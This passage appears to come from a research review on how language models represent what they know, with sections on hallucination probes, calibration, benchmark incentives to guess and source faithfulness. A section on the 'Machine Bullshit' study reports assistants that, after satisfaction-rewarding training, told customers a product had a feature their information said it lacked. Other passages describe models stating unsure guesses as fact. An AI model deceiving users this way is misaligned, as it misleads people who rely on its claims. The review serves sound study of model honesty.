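When a model recalls a fact about a name, early attention heads combine the name's tokens at the last one. Later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. These later heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too, so the feature influences both whether the model declines and whether facts reach its answer.

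*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance. The steps are roughly these:

1. A question activates features that lead the model to decline.
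2. If the name in the question is familiar, it activates known-entity features.
3. The known-entity features inhibit the features for declining.
4. The model answers, using whatever facts it can retrieve.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the fact in question. For example, a model may recognise the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but not recall the title of any paper he wrote. Because the refusal is off, it writes a plausible title.

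Researchers can also cause a model to invent facts by making an unknown name seem familiar to it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but began to invent details once researchers injected signals of familiarity. A similar experiment, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, doubled the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan while Gemma processed Batkin's name. The probability Gemma gave to basketball as Batkin's sport rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. However, those features carry information about Jordan, so Gemma may simply have given Jordan's sport.

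In a misfire, the active signal marks the name as familiar. Nothing in this mechanism marks the answer as false or missing, so any internal sign of the error would have to come from another part of the model. The newest models may not work the same way, but the tools to find out exist. In its alignment assessment of a 2026 model, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another.

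*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that a model can internally distinguish known names from invented ones and still fail to answer questions about the known ones correctly. In four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, two simple measures of how widely activity spreads across a model's neurons separated known names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, before the model had written any of its answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already scored near the maximum. But when asked about 42 well-known athletes, it answered no question fully correctly, and the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 19 fully correctly.

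The same measures separated known names from real but obscure ones, so they were not just detecting made-up spellings. They detect unfamiliarity rather than falsity, so they would presumably flag a real but little-known trial leader as readily as Halvorsen.

### Registering the lack and answering anyway

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty when a model did answer a question. They read the activations of the chat version of an older Gemma model just before its answer. The best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, the same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

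This is an uncertainty signal, and only a moderately accurate one. It can't mark the answer as false, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. It usually activates on sentences reporting that somebody doesn't know something, and those sentences aren't false.

The forum post *Abstention geometry* reports a clearer split in Llama 3.1 8B between the model's prominent representation of whether a question has an answer and its tendency to abstain. So a model can represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it. Like the knowledge direction that Al Zami and colleagues built, this representation concerns the question, not any particular reply.

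Asking a model directly is a poor way to find out whether it knows it is inventing a fact. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the known-name or unknown-name feature shifted its answer only slightly. If the unknown-name feature is active while the model claims to know Wilson Brown, that claim is closer to a known falsehood than any birthplace it invents for him. But a general bias towards "yes" would produce the same claim.

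### Wrong answers from a model that has the right one

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) collects errors that models make despite knowing the answer. The researchers asked trivia questions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Mistral AI, Meta and Google. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the answer if it was right all six times, and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times. The researchers set aside questions with mixed results. They then asked each model the questions it knew again, with some text added in front.

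| Text added before the question | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An instruction to give factual and precise answers | 4–12% |
| A request for help with hard questions, in the voice of some character | 4–13% |
| A story, with typos, about a student who only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H | 11–24% |

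The ranges cover the three models and two sets of questions. One question asked which ocean the Java Trench is in. Mistral's model passed the knowledge test for the correct answer, the Indian Ocean, but answered "Pacific Ocean" after an instruction to be factual. The program took the most probable token in this round, so the error was not a random slip of the kind that Shkolnikov described. However, the knowledge test included three sample questions with answers, and the prompt with the instruction included only one, so some errors may come from having fewer examples.

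"Pacific Ocean" meets the neutral elicitation criterion for a known falsehood, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also require a pressure towards the wrong answer. An instruction to be accurate gives the model no reason to place a trench in the wrong ocean. The added text more likely disrupted retrieval, and the right answer never became active.

When Simhi and colleagues added a further sentence asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", the models corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors they had made despite knowing the answer. When the models didn't know the answer, the same sentence helped in at most about 3% of cases.

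To find out whether the activations differ too, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the answer to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Guessing would score 33%. The classifier scored 60–70% when the errors followed wrong examples and about 50% with the milder prompts. Some of this modest success may come from detecting unfamiliar topics rather than truth, because the questions that a model can't answer tend to be about obscure things. Detecting unfamiliarity alone would therefore pick out many of the errors from ignorance.

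If a model represented its wrong answers as false when it knew the right ones, a classifier trained on ordinary false answers ought to detect these errors. Simhi and colleagues trained such a classifier on questions followed by either the right answer or a plausible wrong one that a language model had written for the purpose. It was always worse at detecting the errors than a classifier trained on the model's own mistakes. With Mistral's model, they could also predict errors from its internal state at the end of the question, before it had written anything. The model had not yet made a false statement, so the classifier must have detected a state in which the model is likely to make an error.

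Whether a model gets a question wrong despite having learned the answer depends on the model as well as the question. When two models had both learned the answers to the same questions, they mostly got different ones wrong. The overlap between their errors was 0.1 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means they got exactly the same questions wrong.

### Errors made with certainty

A model that makes such an error might at least be unsure of its answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this with the story about the student and with a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely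 the probability was spread over the groups.

For each measure, they needed a threshold above which an answer counts as certain. They took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold t that made this total as small as possible:

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

Even with this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. About a fifth of the errors by Mistral's base model had a probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of those by its chat version had a probability of at least 0.9.

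The same questions tended to fall in the certain group under both prompts, whereas random noise would put different questions there each time. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. The researchers also removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct answers worded differently, for example with a synonym. The earlier study had also relied on exact matches, so some of the errors it counted may have been correct answers.

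A detector that looks for low probability will miss these errors, but they aren't necessarily lies. A model could give a false answer a high probability because it was lying, or because it had retrieved the wrong ocean and no conflicting information. All three measures use the model's output, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. To do that, researchers would have to look for the right answer in the activations while the model writes the wrong one.

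### Asking the same question in other words

Being right six times out of six is a strict standard for knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a much looser one, under which a model has access to an answer if any rewording of the question brings it out. They call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion", after a finding in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They call an error that no rewording corrects a "confabulation", using the term more narrowly than Williams and Bayne do.

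The question about the Java Trench could receive any of their four labels:

| First answer | Answers to the reworded questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean | Any | No hallucination |
| Pacific Ocean | "Indian Ocean" at least once | Semantic illusion |
| Pacific Ocean | Never "Indian Ocean", but "I don't know" at least once | Expressed uncertainty |
| Pacific Ocean | Always a wrong ocean, without any doubt | Confabulation |

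Trying more rewordings of a question can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough for that label. The number of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how often no rewording would elicit the right answer.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions asking for a short answer, and five settings for randomness in picking tokens. The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases. In a second version, they also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

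| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I don't know" instruction | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With it | 64% | 4% | 32% |

When allowed to admit ignorance, the models did so on most of the questions where they had previously confabulated. This suggests that they often register that they don't know the answer but say so only when prompted. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because there are 200 combinations of ten paraphrases, four instructions and five settings, and a single "I don't know" among them is enough to change the label. The result shows that a model can express doubt about a question, but it doesn't show that the model registered any doubt when it first gave a wrong answer.

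A single right answer is likewise enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion. In the typical case, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses. There are five oceans, so a model that picked one at random each time would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of naming the right one at least once in ten tries. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases gave no hints, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A model guessing at a surname would almost never guess right. The label therefore depends partly on how many plausible answers there are, and invented names will tend to count as confabulations.

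The researchers ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and scored them separately for each label. The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to the cases of expressed uncertainty, where the model could express doubt without help. With the "I don't know" instruction, these detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. Without it, the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations.

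These methods estimate uncertainty from the model's own words, the agreement between several sampled answers, or the model's activations. The methods that read activations were best at detecting confabulations, which makes sense because a confabulating model expresses no doubt in words. But they also detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions. A falsity signal should produce the opposite result, because a model can mark "Pacific Ocean" as false only if it has access to the right ocean. So these methods are probably detecting a lack of knowledge. The comparison covers only four methods, though, and their results varied widely.

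### Probes for invented names and citations

Trivia answers are short, whereas the pharmacist's summary is a longer text that mixes true and invented details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes for this kind of text in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They wrote prompts that call for many names, dates and references, including questions about court cases and requests for citations. Several open models answered the prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. A detail also counted as invented if the search found too little information to decide.

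The probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1, and a name or citation receives the highest score of any of its tokens. Averaging the token scores would hide many errors, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

| Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC | Long factual answers | Answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with small trainable additions to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 |
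| Improbability of the chosen tokens | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The probes clearly detect something other than low probability. In a long text, a token is often improbable only because the sentence could have continued in many good ways. The probes are still far from reliable. In the long factual answers, the better probe caught 72% of the invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

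The most informative test ran a probe on one model's activations while that model read text written by another. The probe's AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text the reading model had written itself. The reading model has no access to the writing model's activations, so the probe must rely on the text and the reading model's knowledge, and doesn't need any trace of the process of invention. Probes on larger models also did better, whichever model had written the text, as one would expect if they depend on the reading model's knowledge.

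A reading model could react to Halvorsen because it represents the citation as false, or because the name is unfamiliar in this context. Two other kinds of citation could separate these explanations. If a trial's real leader is obscure, a probe for unfamiliarity would flag the correct citation, and a probe for falsity would not. If the model credits the trial to a famous scientist but represents this as false, only the falsity probe should flag it. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is weak on this second kind of error, because each name is real and only the connection between them is wrong.

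Unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe also detected wrong solutions to maths problems, which contain no names to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.86. On the maths problems, it may be responding to falsity or to a more general uncertainty. The probes also have only two classes, supported and invented, so a high score may mean only that a detail is unknown to the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found this problem with two-way truth probes.

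Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop a model in mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it when the probe's score was too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing inventions by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. A probe that accurately detected falsity would have kept those answers. Their loss is what we would expect if the probe detects uncertainty, because a model is often right about things it is unsure of, but a noisy probe for falsity could also cause it.

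## Does a confident guess hide an uncertainty the model represents?

When the pharmacist's model writes "The trial began in March 2019", a reader will assume it is sure of the date. Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker sounds to a reader. A model's internal confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. A confident guess has low internal confidence and high expressed confidence.

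Suppose the model's internal confidence in March 2019 is 40%. It then treats its own answer as more likely wrong than right, which may sound like lying. But compare it with a model that really is lying about the date:

| Start date | Guessing model's confidence | Lying model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 40% | 2% |
| May 2019 | 25% | 95% |
| All other months together | 35% | 3% |

Both models write "March 2019", but the lying model assigns a much higher probability to another month. For the guessing model, March 2019 is the most likely month, even though the model assigns a 60% probability to the trial not having begun then, because that 60% is spread across other months.

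### Can a threshold separate guesses from lies?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a threshold to decide when a statement counts as false for a model. In the table, a threshold of 80% for the denial would count the lie as false but not the guess. But no single threshold works for every question. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. As with an invented surname, the denial of whichever date it states is then almost certain, at 99.7%. The denial of the lie in the table has a probability of only 98%, so any threshold high enough to exclude the blind guess also excludes the lie.

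A blind guess is not a known falsehood just because the model gives it a low probability. A person who picks a date at random and states it as fact is arguably lying, since she knows the date is almost certainly wrong, much as the forger knows that his co-author is made up. But she knows this because she is aware of how she picked the date. A model could give every date the same low probability without representing anything about where its answer came from. For the answer to be a known falsehood, the model also has to represent evidence against it, as the lying model does, or represent that it made the answer up.

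Yes-or-no questions are different because there is only one alternative. If a model assigns a 40% probability to the trial having had a control group, it assigns 60% to there having been none, so "yes" is the answer to which it assigns less probability. Still, 60% is hardly enough to count as a belief that there was no control group. The threshold for belief is partly a matter of convention, so any claim that a model "knew" its answer was false should include the threshold the researchers used.

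### How to read a model's confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, even if she can't tell which days will be wet.

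The most direct measure of confidence is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. Training on text prediction tends to make these probabilities calibrated, because poorly calibrated probabilities make the predictions worse. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Researchers can partly correct for this by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o. If there are two options and their scores differ by 4.1, this correction lowers the favourite's probability from 98% to 73%.

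The corrected confidence distinguished GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. It also predicted when the model would decline to answer. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer, although nobody had given it a threshold.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

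In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had five chat models answer each question five times. They labelled a question "known" to a model if all five of its answers were right and "unknown" if all five were wrong. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, usually predicted the label with more than 85% accuracy, yet the models often answered the unknown questions anyway. Questions with mixed results received neither label, so these results don't show that models represent intermediate degrees of confidence.

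### Does the wording follow the confidence?

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured internal and expressed confidence on the same questions. They define verbal uncertainty by its effect on a listener:

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim, U is what the speaker says and C is the context. Someone who asks for England's 29th largest city is less likely to believe "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" than "Bournemouth", so the hedged answer has a higher VU. The researchers had a language model rate the VU of several answers to each question. They measured internal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

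If models worded their answers according to their internal uncertainty, the two measures would be strongly correlated. The table gives the correlations on three sets of trivia questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Share of PopQA questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
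| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

The largest model's wording followed its uncertainty most closely. The correlations near zero probably understate how well wording follows uncertainty. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its answers all agree, so its semantic entropy is low, as if it were certain, even though its words express maximum doubt. Ji and colleagues point out this flaw, and the two models that refused most often on PopQA have the lowest correlations there. But refusals can't explain the many confident guesses, which were wrong answers with high semantic entropy and no hedge.

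To find verbal uncertainty in the activations, the researchers took a model's average activations on the questions it answered with the most hedging and subtracted the average on those it answered with the least. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made the model hedge less. A direction computed from one set of questions had the same effect on the other two. So a model's tendency to hedge has its own direction, and this tendency can be low when semantic entropy is high.

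This mismatch helps to identify wrong answers. Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations by 0.005 to 0.22 across all three smaller models and all three sets of questions. Some of the gain may be trivial, because refusals have high verbal uncertainty and the researchers never counted them as hallucinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes also estimated both quantities before the model began to answer. Together, these estimates predicted hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA. The model's internal state can therefore help predict a confident guess before the model answers, but on NQ-Open the prediction was hardly better than chance.

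Ji and colleagues also used the hedging direction to correct the wording of answers they detected as likely hallucinations, adding it in proportion to the gap between the model's internal and verbal uncertainty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of confidently worded wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% on average, while correct answers fell from 49% to 46%. Random directions of the same strength also reduced confident errors, but by less. The model mostly expressed doubt or declined to answer more often, rather than finding the right answers, as we would expect if its original answers had hidden uncertainty rather than knowledge of the truth.

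Models can also be asked to state their confidence as a number. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models 3,000 questions whose answers the models could not be expected to know, about invented entities, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on a combination of restraint (declining to answer) and the calibration of its stated confidence, and the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Models that showed more restraint did not reliably state better-calibrated confidence when they did answer, so the two may be largely separate abilities, though 14 models are too few to rule out a relationship.

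### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to guess, much as it does students. A model that is 40% confident in an answer gets 0.4 points on average by guessing, and even a random guess at someone's birthday gets 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

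The same incentive may exist during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If they score detailed, confident answers above accurate ones, they push the model towards fabrication. DeVilling makes a similar complaint about human raters.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) updates the group's earlier argument and compares two OpenAI models on hard factual questions. In a separate run, the models were also told that errors carried no penalty and that they should always make their best guess.

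| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

GPT-5-mini's results are also evidence about its uncertainty. When free to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the full set, but this added only 5.8 percentage points of right answers. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, assuming its other answers stayed about the same. GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining the questions it was likely to get wrong. Omitting the instruction to guess is like neutral elicitation for uncertainty, because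 it reveals doubt that the model's guesses would hide.

To remove the incentive to guess, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess at 40% confidence has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is better. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better.

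### Do models respond to the penalty?

The proposal works only if a model can compare its confidence with the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally declined more questions as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

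Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller models follow such thresholds, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, models declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold. One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

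The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own confidence. To rule this out, Moon showed each model its earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So a model may state a guess without hedging even when it has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. Declining doesn't show that a model is unsure either, since a single line about the reply format made these models decline nearly everything.

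Other models seem to have the information but use it poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which a model learns the penalty, states its confidence and decides whether to answer. According to Moon, the models' decisions hardly changed as the penalty rose, but applying a cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards could improve the scores. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%. A possible explanation is that GPT-4o has its own cut-off and only partly adjusts it to instructions.

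The argument about incentives concerns how developers train and select models, so these results don't refute it. A model shaped by years of right-or-wrong grading might well ignore a new rule in its prompt. But the results do suggest that rewriting the instructions on tests will achieve little unless developers also train models to follow them. Moon's attempt to do so was only partly successful, since a version of OLMo 3 trained on some thresholds did not consistently follow others. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

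### When claims stop following beliefs

A model that guesses when unsure may still prefer the answers it finds likeliest. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure whether it does with the Bullshit Index, named after Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to truth:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between a model's belief in each statement, from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The researchers estimate the belief by putting the question to the model as multiple choice and reading the probability of its first token. The correlation is

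r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs in the statements it calls true and false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5. This gives r = 0.99 and an index of 0.01. Other patterns of claims give different results:

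| Statements it claims are true | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that systematically lies gets the same low index as a sincere one, because its claims also depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of r to tell the two apart. A model with a high index can also assert statements it represents as false. In the last row, the model asserts a statement to which it assigns only a 10% probability and denies one to which it assigns 80%.

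The index also misses confident guesses. Suppose there are four possible start dates, and the model gives one a 40% probability and the others 20% each. If it claims the first is correct and the others are not, r is exactly 1 and the index is 0. The correlation reflects that the model chose its most likely answer, but not that it stated a 40% belief as fact.

To see how training affects truthfulness, Liang and colleagues simulated an online shop. A customer who can see only the prices asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it doesn't, or given no information about it. The researchers tested two Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

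| What the assistant's information states | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Liang and colleagues call the false or unfounded claims in the last two rows deceptive, but only those in the last row are known falsehoods. When the assistant is told that a phone lacks 5G, it has clear evidence against its claim, which meets the contextual test for belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. When it is told nothing about 5G, it has no evidence either way, so its claim is a confident guess or a fabrication, and may even be true.

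The training could have damaged the models' grasp of the product information, in which case they might not represent even the claims in the last row as false. Liang and colleagues think this mostly did not happen, because the models' claims changed much more than their multiple-choice answers about the same features, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. This suggests that the models still had the information but their claims depended on it less. However, the multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model represents while making a sale.

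Both models are also small and old (from 2023 and 2024), and their training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current assistants do this. The design would still suit an experiment on activations, because the assistant can write "This phone supports 5G" in all three conditions. If a model represents the product information accurately, its activations should show a falsity signal when the feature is absent and an uncertainty signal when it is unspecified.

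## Does a model register that a summary goes beyond its source?

The pharmacist's report covers only adults, but the summary adds that the drug is safe for children. If she replaced the report with one that also found the drug safe for children, the source would support this claim, but the claim's truth would not change. If a model already represents the claim as true with high confidence, its truth direction should give the same reading with either report in the context. To register the difference, the model needs a support signal, which it can compute only by comparing the summary with the report.

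A falsity signal could still appear, because the summary also implies that the report found this, and a model that had checked the report could represent that implication as false. But a probe trained on plain factual sentences may not respond to an implied claim about a document.

In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfaithful summaries and factual errors produce similar activations in Llama-2-7B. They trained one classifier on the model's last-layer activations for news summaries and another on its activations for factual answers. The first classified new summaries with 74% accuracy, and the second classified new answers with 76%. When the researchers tested each classifier on the other's test set, accuracy fell to 53% and 52%, close to chance.

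This fits the idea that support and truth have separate signals, but the summaries and answers also differ in length and format, which could have made the classifiers fail. Ying and colleagues found a common truth direction only when they trained on several domains together, and nobody tried that here. The paper also lists identical transfer results for a second model, Vicuna-7B, but they don't match Vicuna's scores elsewhere in the paper, so probably only the Llama results support the finding. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern, with probes transferring between similar tasks but failing on very different ones.

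### Contradicting a source and adding to it

"The drug had no side effects" contradicts the pharmacist's report, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. "The drug is safe for children" adds a claim that the report doesn't make, which they call an extrinsic hallucination. The report contains evidence against the first claim but not the second.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, measured how common each kind is. They had 14 models summarise news articles, then used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into separate facts and check each one against the article. They counted a fact as an error if the article didn't support it, even if it was true. They then examined by hand 100 errors from the models that did well on this test. In 83, the model had misprocessed the article, often by getting a name or an action wrong. The other 17 brought in outside facts, and 11 of those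 came from OLMo 7B, the weakest model in the group.

The proportions depend on the task. When the models rewrote passages in simpler language, 49 of 100 errors were insertions of new information. A pharmacist may therefore get more claims like the one about children when asking for a plain-language version than when asking for a summary. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may make a different mix of errors.

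Ravichander and colleagues compared summaries with articles and did not look at activations, so they could not tell when the error in each of the 83 cases arose or whether the model represented it as false. A model might confuse two patients while reading the article, in which case nothing inside it contradicts its summary. It might instead read correctly and make the same error while writing, and then its activations may still contain the right version.

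### Reading against remembering

A model writing a summary uses the source text, which influences its next word only through attention, and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. A good summary needs both, since the model has to know what "hepatotoxic" means before it can report liver damage. The summary can go beyond its source when the model takes a claim from its training that it should have taken from the source.

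A simple way to estimate the mix is to measure how much of the model's attention goes to earlier text. Wang and colleagues found that this "lookback ratio" was higher for faithful summaries. A classifier using the ratio was 83% accurate on Llama-2-7B's summaries, compared with 74% for one using the activations.

A model's attention can also shift toward its own earlier sentences during a long summary. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries by Llama 3.1 8B into fifths and used another model to score how well the source supported each fifth. For documents of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. By the end, Llama was attending much more to what it had already written. Mistral-7B's attention stayed steady, and its scores didn't consistently fall. Summarising the document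 in chunks and merging the results nearly eliminated the drop in Llama's scores.

Two detectors, ReDeEP and LUMINA, score how much a response draws on the provided text and how much on the model's stored knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) lists AUROCs of 0.824 for ReDeEP and 0.857 for LUMINA on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage. The two detectors were scored on responses by different models.

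A newer detector, DarkLens, takes its memory score from ReDeEP. To measure reliance on the source, it reads directions in the activations that barely affect the probabilities of the next word, according to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026). So a model may carry information about the origin of its content in a form that has little direct effect on its wording.

None of these scores measures falsity. A model usually believes what it remembers, so a high memory score suggests that an unsupported claim is sincere. The scores don't quite measure support either, because a model can remember a fact that the source also contains, or attend closely to a source and misread it.

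### A second model that only reads

Rathmayr and colleagues looked for a support signal in a model that had not written the response. This model, which they call the observer, reads the source, the question and the finished response once, and generates no text. They average its activations at a middle layer over the response's tokens, compress the average to 512 numbers, and train a linear classifier to predict whether the annotators marked anything in the response as unsupported.

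They trained the classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others. Six models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, wrote the responses. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters served as observers.

| Test | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| All responses | 0.879–0.894 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.861–0.880 |
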